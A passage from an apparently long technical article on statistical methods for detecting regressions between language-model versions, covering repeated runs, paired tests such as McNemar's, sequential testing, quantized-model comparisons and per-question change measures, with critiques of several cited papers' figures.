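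For a fixed number of answers, the most precise design is a single run of as many different questions as possible. But somebody has to write and check new questions, which can cost far more than running them. The best number of runs is then

K = √( (P/D) × (cost of writing a question / cost of running it once on both versions) )

In the example, P/D is 4. If a question costs $50 to write and $2 to run, the best K is √(4 × 25), or 10. If it costs $2 to write, two runs are enough.

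A company that cares only about these 500 questions, perhaps because they are its customers' actual tasks, can leave D out of the formula. The standard error then falls from 2.0 points with one run to 0.6 with ten and 0.4 with thirty, so the extra runs may be worth doing.

### Counting one question thirty times

An evaluator who runs 500 questions 30 times has 15,000 graded answers per version, and the correct standard error is 1.1 points. Treating the answers as if they came from 15,000 different questions gives a standard error of √(0.25/15,000), or 0.4 points. Statisticians call this mistake false replication, or pseudoreplication.

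Suppose the candidate scores 1 point lower. The wrong standard error gives a p-value of 0.014, which makes the drop look like a regression, while the correct one gives 0.35. If two versions were equally good at questions of this kind, using the wrong standard error would cause a false alarm in about 45% of comparisons instead of 5%. Performance engineers can make the same mistake by treating thousands of timings from a single run as independent, as the Mono benchmarks showed.

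The general rule is that groups of m results with a correlation of r inflate the variance by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here each question forms a group of 30 results, and the correlation within each group is D/(D + P), or 0.2. The factor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 15,000 results are only as informative as about 2,200 independent ones.

An evaluator can avoid the mistake by averaging each version's K scores on each question, then subtracting one version's average from the other's. This gives 500 differences, regardless of the number of runs. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √500, which the evaluator can calculate without knowing D or P.

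Knowing D and P does help in deciding whether to pay for more runs. P is easy to estimate from how much repeated answers to the same question vary. D is the variance of the 500 averaged differences minus P/K. Without the subtraction, the estimate of D in the example with five runs would be 0.09, nearly twice the true value of 0.05. When Wang tested the estimate on real answers to mathematics problems, with five answers per question, skipping the subtraction produced a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 data points.

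All of this assumes that each answer varies independently of the others in its run. If a server fault or a changed judge shifts a whole run by a point, adding questions won't average out the shift, so the evaluator needs separate runs at different times.

### How large the two kinds of noise are

Extra runs are most useful when P is much larger than D. Wang compared every model with every other, question by question, on many benchmarks, and measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs. Some benchmarks had only one answer per question, which is enough to estimate the total noise. Others had repeated answers, which let Wang separate the two kinds of noise. MATH500 had about 1,000 answers per question from each model.

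The finding that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise applies to temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error, so P was more than four times D. The example above, with a ratio of exactly 4, is therefore fairly cautious.

The ratio was far higher for two coding models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Their prediction standard error was about six times their data standard error, so P was about 36 times D. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about 24% of its single-answer value. Wang instead averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints of each model, which raised the difference between the models from 1.7 standard errors (p = 0.09) to 3.5 (p = 0.0005). A new version of a model is often closely related to the old one,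 so repeated runs may be especially useful for finding regressions.

Wang also shows what this can mean for HumanEval, a small benchmark with 164 programming problems. The table gives the score difference that two models scoring about 50% would need for a p-value below 0.05.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
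| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired comparison, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired comparison, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing removes much of the data noise, and averaging removes the prediction noise. Either method alone leaves the other kind of noise in place, so the large gain comes only from using both. A true difference equal to the value in the last column would reach significance only about half the time.

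Evaluators who have only one answer per question can use a rule of thumb from the same data. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the drop from 80% to 78% would have a p-value of about 0.26. That is lower than the 0.44 from comparing the two scores without pairing, but still far from significant.

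The rule fails on multiple-choice benchmarks when models do little better than guessing. Wang's data all come from benchmarks that grade answers for correctness, so the ratio of P to D could be quite different in tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

Averaging over enough runs will make even a trivial difference statistically significant. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and a second has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the evaluator can be sure that the second model is better. But a product that asks each question many times and takes the majority answer would get all 100 right with either model.

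### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong, so the questions are not independent. Miller recommended clustered standard errors for such benchmarks in 2024. They add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

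SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over groups ( Σ within the group (d − average d) )² )

where d is the difference between the versions on one question. If deviations within a group mostly point the same way, they add up and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Suppose the 500 questions are 100 passages with five questions each, and the differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.3. The inflation factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the benchmark is only as informative as 227 independent questions. Adding a sixth question to every passage would raise that effective number to 240, while adding 20 new passages with five questions each would raise it to 273. If there are also repeated runs, the evaluator should average them for each question before calculating the clustered standard error.

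### Where the normal approximation fails

The standard error can be converted into a confidence interval or a p-value only if the average is roughly normally distributed. Wang considers this assumption safe above about 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues put the minimum at a few hundred.

Whether a test has enough questions also depends on how many the model gets wrong. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%. Even 500 questions can be too few. For a model that gets 498 right, the normal approximation gives an interval from 99.0% to slightly above 100%, which is impossible. Two wrong answers give the evaluator very little information about how often the model fails. A paired comparison has the same problem when the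 versions disagree on only a handful of questions.

### What 92 comparisons can show

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell strong proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and the model has to pick that one. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time.

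A model that guesses on all 92 pairs has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points. About 95% of such scores fall between 40% and 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60% (55 pairs), the highest of 19 models, which Baig and colleagues call narrowly above chance. Even that may overstate the result, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one scored at least that high.

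The pairs also overlap because they come from only 50 proposals. Before Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. Even with the limit, a model's judgment of a single proposal can change the model's score by up to 11 points, which is more than the difference between guessing and the best score.

If the overlap makes the benchmark about as informative as 50 independent pairs, the standard error for guessing rises to 7.1 points and Fable 5 is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. The p-value for its 17-point gap to the human researchers would rise from 0.01, which assumes independent pairs, to 0.06. The true effect of the overlap could be smaller or larger.

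The LessWrong version of *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. This is 3.3 standard errors above chance if the pairs are independent, so it is much better evidence of some ability than the overall score, although Fable 5 is still the best of 19. The breakdown also implies that the model got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. When they removed the prompt, accuracy on the same-prompt pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

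A score near 50% from a newer model would be weak evidence of a regression in judging research from Fable 5's 60%. For two models near chance, the standard error of the difference is about 7.3 points, so the newer model would have to score below about 46% to differ significantly from Fable 5. Fable 5's score is also the highest of 19 noisy scores, so it is likely to overstate the model's ability.

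A score would be significantly below chance if the model got 36 or fewer pairs right. That would suggest the model consistently prefers something the researchers disliked, since a model with no judgment would average 50%.

Repeated runs would do little to settle these questions. Baig and colleagues' scores already average two prompts and both orders of the proposals, and more runs would still cover the same 50 proposals. The benchmark would need nearly 1,600 independent pairs to detect, with 80% power, a true 5-point decline between two models that score near chance and answer each pair once.

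### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A team that fixes the number of runs in advance may keep running trials long after the answer is clear. But stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate. If the team plans 100 trials and applies an ordinary 5% test after every ten, the rate rises to about 19%, because noise has ten chances to cross the threshold.

The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows a check after every trial. Suppose an agent succeeded at a task 90% of the time, and the team wants to know whether a new version has fallen to 80%. After each trial, it calculates how much more likely the results so far are at 80% than at 90%:

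LR = (0.8/0.9)^successes × (0.2/0.1)^failures

Every failure doubles this likelihood ratio, and every success multiplies it by 0.89. It takes about six successes to cancel one failure. If the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the regression, the limits are

report a regression if LR ≥ (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18

accept 90% if LR ≤ 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105

Any series of results that reaches the limit of 18 is at least 18 times as likely when the true rate is 80% as when it is 90%. The test should reach that limit 90% of the time when the true rate is 80%, so it can reach the limit no more than about 5% of the time (90%/18) when the true rate is 90%.

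| Failures so far | Accept 90% once successes reach | Report a regression if successes are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 25 | – |
| 5 | 49 | 4 |
| 10 | 78 | 34 |
| 15 | 108 | 63 |

Twenty straight successes lower the ratio to 0.095 and end the test in favor of a 90% success rate. Five straight failures raise it to 32 and end the test with an alarm. While the ratio is between the limits, the team runs another trial.

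A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates needs about 101 trials. The SPRT needs 55 to 60 on average if the true rate is either 90% or 80%. It takes longest when the true rate is around 85%, averaging more than 80 trials and sometimes needing far more than 100. It detects a large regression sooner, after fewer than 30 trials on average if the rate has fallen to 71%.

These numbers hold only if the team already knows the baseline's rate. If the team has to measure both versions, a fixed test needs about 215 trials of each. The SPRT also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Repeating one task meets this condition but gives little information about other tasks. In a benchmark, the questions must come in random order, because a file that starts with the easy ones could well produce 20 straight successes.

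### AgentAssay and the price of a test

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds the SPRT into a tool that tests agents for regressions and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 80% of the time, and it succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, which includes 80%, so the result is inconclusive. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 83% to 94%, so the agent passes.

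The inconclusive verdict prevents the common error in CI of treating "no significant drop" as proof that nothing got worse. It also gives a sequential test a sensible result when it reaches its maximum number of trials without crossing either limit. In the example, the likelihood ratio after 45 successes and 5 failures is 0.16, still between the limits. A team that can run only 50 trials should decide in advance whether an inconclusive result blocks the release.

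Bhardwaj estimates that a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 100 per scenario to detect a 10-point drop. Checking 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 agent runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. The paper's own 7,605 trials cost only $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, 5,000 runs would cost roughly $150, so running fewer trials would save little money.

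The paper's abstract gives a saving of 78% from the SPRT, while its introduction gives about 50%. Both are possible, depending on the agent's true success rate. In the example of 90% against 80%, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time would finish after about 23 trials on average, a saving of 77% compared with a fixed test. An agent at 90% or 80% would save a little over 40%. A team can therefore expect the larger saving only for agents clearly better than the required rate, and may need much longer tests in doubtful cases.

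Bhardwaj also reports that adjusting the number of trials to how much an agent's results vary cuts the trials needed by a factor of four to seven. This is plausible for stable agents, because the variance of a single result is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but 0.0475 at 95%, about a fifth as much. However, the reduction is relative to a plan that assumes the worst-case variance, so a team that already uses its agent's past success rate to choose the number of trials would gain little.

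The claimed saving of 100% comes from analyzing recorded runs instead of starting new ones. Recorded runs can show which tools an agent used or whether it broke a rule, at no extra model cost. But runs of the old version don't show how often the new version succeeds, so comparing success rates still requires running the new version.

AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints", which summarize features such as an agent's use of tools and the structure of its output. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected 86% of behavioral changes where pass/fail tests detected none. A fingerprint contains much more information than a pass or fail, so it should need fewer trials to reveal a change. But an agent that switches to a better search tool will also have a new fingerprint. A team can use fingerprints to find versions that deserve a closer look without running many trials, but it still needs success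 rates to tell whether the change made the agent worse.

A team that tests 50 scenarios separately also has to correct for multiple comparisons, because an unchanged agent would otherwise have a 92% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction lowers the accepted risk of a false alarm to 0.1% per scenario. In the SPRT, this raises the threshold for reporting a regression from 18 to 900, so an alarm would require at least ten failures instead of five.

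## Which test fits two versions that answered the same questions?

Welch's t-test, which EnergyTrackr uses, treats two sets of energy readings as separate samples. This is correct for energy, because the baseline's seventh run has no special connection to the candidate's seventh run. On a benchmark, however, both versions answer question 7, and if it is hard, both will probably get it wrong. The information that a two-sample test wastes is the covariance in the formula for the variance of a difference:

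Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

A two-sample test assumes that the covariance between the two versions' scores is zero, but in practice it is usually positive (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of r, a two-sample test needs 1/(1 − r) times as many questions as a paired one. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" and gives an example in which pairing cuts the variance by a third, which has the same effect as adding 50% more questions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks and found that the two-sample formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

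### McNemar's test

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard paired test is one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapt it to detect regressions in language models. Suppose two versions answer the same 500 questions:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 365 | 35 (lost) |
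| Baseline wrong | 19 (gained) | 81 |

The baseline scores (365 + 35)/500, or 80%, and the candidate scores (365 + 19)/500, or 76.8%. The 365 questions that both got right cancel out when we subtract one score from the other, so the difference comes only from questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the candidate loses b questions and gains c, out of N, the drop is (b − c)/N, which is 3.2 points here.

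If the two versions are equally accurate on questions of this kind, a question is as likely to be lost as gained. Each flip is then like the toss of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability that b + c tosses produce at least b heads:

p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summing over k from b to b + c

The probability of 35 or more heads in 54 tosses is 0.020. A two-sample test on the same scores gives 0.11, because its standard error for the difference is 2.6 points instead of 1.5. The paired 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.3 to 6.1 points, so the candidate is probably worse, but perhaps only slightly.

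Both p-values are one-sided, so they count only declines. The two-sided values would be twice as large. A one-sided test suits a team that only wants to block regressions, but the team has to choose the direction before it sees the scores. If it instead tests whichever version scored worse, it doubles its false alarm rate.

The same 3.2-point drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many questions flipped:

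| Lost | Gained | Flips | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 0.00002 |
| 35 | 19 | 54 | 0.020 |
| 58 | 42 | 100 | 0.067 |
| 93 | 77 | 170 | 0.125 |

If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 170 flips. A paired test would then have no advantage, and its p-value would be close to that of the two-sample test.

The exact test is a little too cautious, because the number of heads can only be a whole number. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate for up to 100 pairs and found that it never exceeded 3.7% at the 5% threshold. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives p = 0.015 in the example, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. The choice matters less with more data. In Kotawala's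 simulations with 500 questions, the exact test had a median power of 76% and the mid-p test 79%. The team should still pick one version beforehand, because the choice can change which side of the threshold a result falls on. For a gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions, Kotawala got p = 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one.

### Graded scores and repeated runs

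A permutation test can use grades such as 7 out of 10, which McNemar's test can't. It takes the difference between the two versions' grades on each question. If the versions are equally good, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and checks how often the average drop is at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose a judge grades six essays from each version, and the baseline's grades minus the candidate's are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, for a total of 8. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, 4 give a total of 8 or more, so p is 4/64, or 0.06. A test that counts only how many essays the candidate did worse on, here five of six, would give 7/64, or 0.11, because it leaves out how much worse the candidate did.

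Chandrahas's software goes through every combination for up to 12 questions. For larger benchmarks, programs draw a random sample of m combinations and calculate

p = (number with at least the observed drop + 1) / (m + 1)

When every answer is either right or wrong, this test gives almost exactly the same result as McNemar's, because questions on which the versions agree have a difference of zero, and changing the sign of zero has no effect.

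Kübler and colleagues tried the permutation test on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by its similarity to the closest correct one. A compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 58.2%, against 59.2% for the original. The test gave p = 0.0014. When they counted every score above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong, p rose to 0.047.

The same test works for repeated runs if the evaluator first averages each version's scores on each question, which avoids the false replication described earlier. Kübler and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B 24 times on each question of two benchmarks. When they cut the amount of text it could process from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, its average score fell by 7.0 points. The p-value was 0.00001, the smallest that their 100,000 permutations could produce. An unchanged model scored 0.5 points higher on a rerun, with a p-value of 0.76.

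### Testing compressed models

In their main experiment, Kübler and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, making the model cheaper to run but possibly worse. They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. For the 70B model, they left out the 5,000 mathematics questions because a formatting problem pushed even the original model's score close to zero.

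The first experiment covered four changes to how the 8B model was run that should make no difference: running it again, using other serving software, using one GPU instead of eight, and using another type of GPU. Even at temperature zero, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped. In the plain rerun, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. All but three of these flips were on MATH, where the model writes out its solutions and a rounding error has many chances to change the outcome. None of the four changes produced a difference that was close to statistically significant.

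The table shows the compressed versions. In the names, w4a16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the model's intermediate results). FP8 is an 8-bit number format. KV-FP8 keeps the original weights but uses FP8 for the attention calculation and the stored data it uses. The sparse version has some weights removed. The p-values come from the exact one-sided McNemar test on all questions together.

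| Model | Version | Flips | Drop in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | w4a16 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| | KV-FP8 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| | FP8 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| | FP8-dynamic | 7.6% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| | w8a8 | 7.5% | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| | w8a16 | 4.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | w4a16 | 53.1% | 39.46 | below 0.00001 |
| | w8a8 | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| | KV-FP8 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
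| | FP8-dynamic | 3.2% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | w4a16 | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.00001 |
| | FP8-dynamic | 6.8% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Sparse | 21.0% | 2.59 | below 0.00001 |

The test flags seven of the 13 versions at the 5% threshold. The large drop in the 70B w4a16 version probably came from a bug in the serving software, since Kübler and colleagues saw a much smaller drop when they spot-checked that version with a different program.

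A rule that flags any drop of more than 2 points would have caught only two of the seven. A rule that flags any version with at least 5% flips would have missed the w8a8 and KV-FP8 versions of the 70B model and flagged four versions that show no sign of a decline. Detecting a regression requires comparing losses with gains, not just counting flips. On the 8B model, FP8 and KV-FP8 flipped almost the same number of questions, but FP8 lost 1,095 and gained 1,106, while KV-FP8 lost 1,241 and gained 1,042.

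For the 70B w8a8 version's 0.61-point drop, a paired test gave a p-value of 0.00001, whereas a two-sample test would have given 0.11.

### One verdict from several benchmarks

Besides pooling all the questions, Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks using a largest-drop test and Fisher's method. The three methods can give quite different results. The table shows all three for two versions of the 8B model. The p-values for the single benchmarks were calculated from the published counts.

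| Benchmark | w8a16: lost / gained | p | KV-FP8: lost / gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 79 / 83 | 0.65 | 250 / 234 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 17 / 4 | 0.004 | 25 / 25 | 0.56 |
| IFEval | 30 / 26 | 0.34 | 23 / 23 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 303 / 270 | 0.09 | 448 / 347 | 0.0002 |
| MMLU-Pro | 138 / 163 | 0.93 | 479 / 393 | 0.002 |
| MuSR | 10 / 3 | 0.05 | 16 / 20 | 0.80 |
| Pooled | 577 / 549 | 0.21 | 1,241 / 1,042 | 0.00002 |
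| Largest drop | | 0.014 | | 0.0009 |
| Fisher | | 0.013 | | 0.0004 |

The largest-drop test calculates z = (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. For w8a16, the highest is GPQA's, at 13/√21 = 2.8. A simulation then replaces every flip on every benchmark with a coin toss, repeats this many times, and records how often the highest z is at least that large. The p-value accounts for picking the worst of six benchmarks because the simulation does the same.

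Fisher's method combines the p-values of the T benchmarks into

X = −2 × Σ ln(p)

If nothing got worse, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to X and one of 0.004 adds 11, so a single very small p-value can decide the result.

The most powerful method depends on how the regression is spread across the benchmarks. Suppose there are ten benchmarks with 500 flips each. If 52% of the flips are losses on every benchmark, the pooled test detects the decline about 88% of the time and the largest-drop test 38%. If instead 58% are losses on one benchmark and the other nine are unchanged, the pooled test detects it 30% of the time and the largest-drop test 85%. In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, Fisher's method came between the other two in both situations. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) describes a proof that any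 method whose result always rises with the individual p-values is the most powerful one in some setting, so no method is best in every case.

The pooled test gives the same result however the team divides the questions into benchmarks. But gains in one area can hide losses in another. With w8a16, for example, a net gain of 25 questions on MMLU-Pro outweighed a net loss of 13 on GPQA.

Kübler and colleagues call a decline significant if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This adds w8a16 to the flagged versions, although their discussion does not mention it. The rule also allows a false alarm rate of up to 15% per version, and they tested 13 compressed versions. A Bonferroni correction for all 39 tests would lower the threshold to 0.0013, which would still flag six versions but not w8a16 or the 70B KV-FP8 version. The paper bases its claim that the tests can confidently detect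 a drop of 0.3% on the KV-FP8 result, so that claim is too strong. The evidence for drops of 0.6 points or more is much better.

### Dropping the questions that never flip

In the example with 500 questions, we could delete the 446 on which the versions agreed and still have 35 losses, 19 gains and a p-value of 0.020. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because they add to the cost of testing but provide no evidence.

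It is hard to know which questions these are before testing the candidate. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Removing these leaves 6,428 questions (the paper gives 6,807).

They then checked how many real flips the smaller set would have caught. It kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips for w4a16, a loss of 14%, and 1,662 of the 1,864 for KV-FP8, a loss of 11%. Some questions only look stable, because a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting it right in all ten runs.

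Trimming also requires ten runs of the full benchmark first, which produce about 120,000 answers. Each later test needs 5,604 fewer answers, so trimming reduces the total only after 22 candidates. This may suit a company that tests many compressed copies of one model, but a team that releases a few new versions a year would generate more answers than it saved.

A trimmed benchmark no longer measures accuracy, and it exaggerates the size of a drop. In the example, keeping only the 54 flipped questions turns the 3.2-point decline into a 30-point one. The team needs the full set to judge whether the regression is large enough to matter.

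It can also miss a regression. If the baseline had always answered 15 of the 35 lost questions correctly, excluding those 15 would leave 20 losses and 19 gains, and the p-value would be 0.50. This is a serious risk with newly trained versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found that a new version was most likely to do worse on questions the old version usually got right, though this is partly because those questions had little room for improvement.

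### Limits for newly trained versions

Kübler and colleagues compare each model with altered copies of itself, which mostly give the same answers. Versions with different training disagree more often. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open models on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions and counted flips on 17% to 29% of them. On the same benchmark, the quantized copies of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 2.5% to 10% of questions.

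More flips mean more noise. For a one-sided test at the 5% threshold with 80% power, the number of questions needed is about

N = 6.2 × f / δ²

where f is the share of questions that flip and δ is the true drop. Detecting a 1-point drop takes about 2,500 questions if 4% of them flip, but about 11,000 if 18% do. With the 20,282 questions that Kübler and colleagues used for the 70B model, a true drop of 0.3 points would be detected about two-thirds of the time at the flip rate of its KV-FP8 version. At a flip rate of 18%, the chance would be about one in four.

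McNemar's test also assumes that questions flip independently, but new training may improve a model's answers in one subject and worsen them in another. Kotawala examined two models that were neighbors in an MMLU-Pro ranking and 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, so when Kotawala treated each of the 14 subjects as a group, the number rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Fourteen groups allow only a rough estimate, but the ordinary test greatly overstates the evidence for a team that wants to generalize to other subjects.

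Pairing also doesn't show whether a difference would recur if the developer trained both versions again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes whether two particular results differ from whether the methods behind them differ. A release decision depends on the particular version, but a developer who wants to know whether a new training method causes regressions would have to train several models with it.

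A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two versions are equally good. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3 8B, Sheng and Lu counted 277 lost questions, and the accuracy change implies about 259 gained. The score fell by 0.6 points with a p-value of 0.23, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.9. The w8a8 copy of Llama 3.1 8B was not significantly worse either, and its interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.3. A team that could tolerate a loss of 1 point has good evidence that the w8a8 copy is acceptable on these benchmarks, but not that Llama 3.1 8B is. To decide formally, the team would need to test whether the candidate is worse by more than the chosen margin.

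## Can a stable average hide regressions on single questions?

A candidate can pass every test of its average score and still have become much worse at some of the questions. Suppose two versions each answer a benchmark of 100 questions many times:

| Questions | Baseline success rate | Candidate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 on history | 90% | 90% |
| 30 on law | 50% | 90% |
| 30 on physics | 90% | 50% |
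| All 100 | 78% | 78% |

The average is the same, but a customer who asks about physics will now get wrong answers five times as often.

### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Two copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images. Two classifiers with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would have negative flips on about 17%.

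In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for HellaSwag, and accuracy rose only from 72.7% with Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2. Yet 10.3% of the questions were negative flips, offset by about 10.4% that changed from wrong to right.

Published flip rates are not always comparable. Both of these papers divide the negative flips by all questions, while Sheng and Lu divide by the questions the old model got right. By Sheng and Lu's definition, the HellaSwag figure would be 14.1%. The prompt also affects the rate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a search result is relevant. It reports regressions on 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a rubric when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash.

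A flip count also includes noise. Between two runs of an unchanged model, the expected rate of negative flips equals the prediction variance, which is one question in six for model C in the earlier example.

### The Reliable Change Index

To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index (RCI) from clinical psychology, where it serves to judge whether one patient has changed by more than the measurement error. For each question,

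RCI = (p2 − p1) / S, with S = √(SEM1² + SEM2²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

p1 and p2 are the shares of correct answers that the baseline and the candidate give to a question. SD is the standard deviation of these shares across all questions for one version. r is their reliability, which measures how well one half of the answers to each question agrees with the other half and is at most 1. A change counts as reliable if the RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

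Cacioli took 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Four small open models answered each one ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| S | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Reliably better | 321 (or about 220) | 306 |
| Reliably worse | 270 (or about 206) | 254 |

Qwen's accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, equivalent to 56 questions, but the model became reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Most of these changes were large, and the median change was nine answers in ten.

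For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the RCI with a single run of each version at temperature zero. The single runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the RCI classed as changed. They showed a flip on 329 questions, of which the RCI classed 83 (25%) as unchanged. Those 83 are only about 5% of all the unchanged questions, not 25% as the paper's abstract says. These percentages are error rates only if the RCI classed the questions correctly.

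### How much of the change is noise?

The RCI uses the same S for every question, although some questions are much noisier than others. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies with difficulty. If a Qwen question falls from ten right answers out of ten to eight, the RCI is −0.2/0.055, or −3.6, and the question counts as reliably worse. Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts of right and wrong answers, gives a p-value of 0.47 for the same drop. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores will differ by at least two answers about half the time.

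Still, noise can't explain most of the Qwen result. The older Qwen model was always right or always wrong on 1,716 of the 2,000 questions, so relatively few questions were noisy. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that noise alone produces a gap of 0.2 or more is at most the gap's variance divided by 0.2². With S = 0.055, noise should produce at most about 150 false changes in 2,000 questions, compared with the 560 changes observed. For the Llama pair, the limit is about 360, so noise could explain much more of that result.

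Cacioli's test of Qwen's 254 losses seems to check whether they outnumber the gains, not whether they are noise. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found no more than 299 losses in 95% of the shuffles, concluding that chance could have produced the 254. However, the shuffles seem to have kept each version's ten answers to a question together. If a question fell from nine right answers to one, swapping the labels turns a loss of eight into a gain of eight, and the question still counts as changed. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes gives 280 losses on average and a 95% limit of about 299, which matches the published figure. Shuffling that question's 20 answers individually would test for noise, and a gap of eight or more would then appear in only about one shuffle in 900.

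The Llama figures are inconsistent. The detailed counts add up to 591 changed questions, but the full-benchmark percentages imply 426, which also fits the published chance level of 229. If 591 questions changed, the chance level would be about 315, and the 270 Llama losses would fall below it as well.

The abstract also makes the changes look more common than they were. It reports that 47% of Qwen questions improved and 39% deteriorated, but these are shares of only 652 questions. Cacioli excluded the other 1,348, about two-thirds of the benchmark, because they showed no change. Both versions got them right every time or wrong every time. Cacioli excluded 1,048 questions from the Llama comparison for the same reason.

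### Regression to the mean

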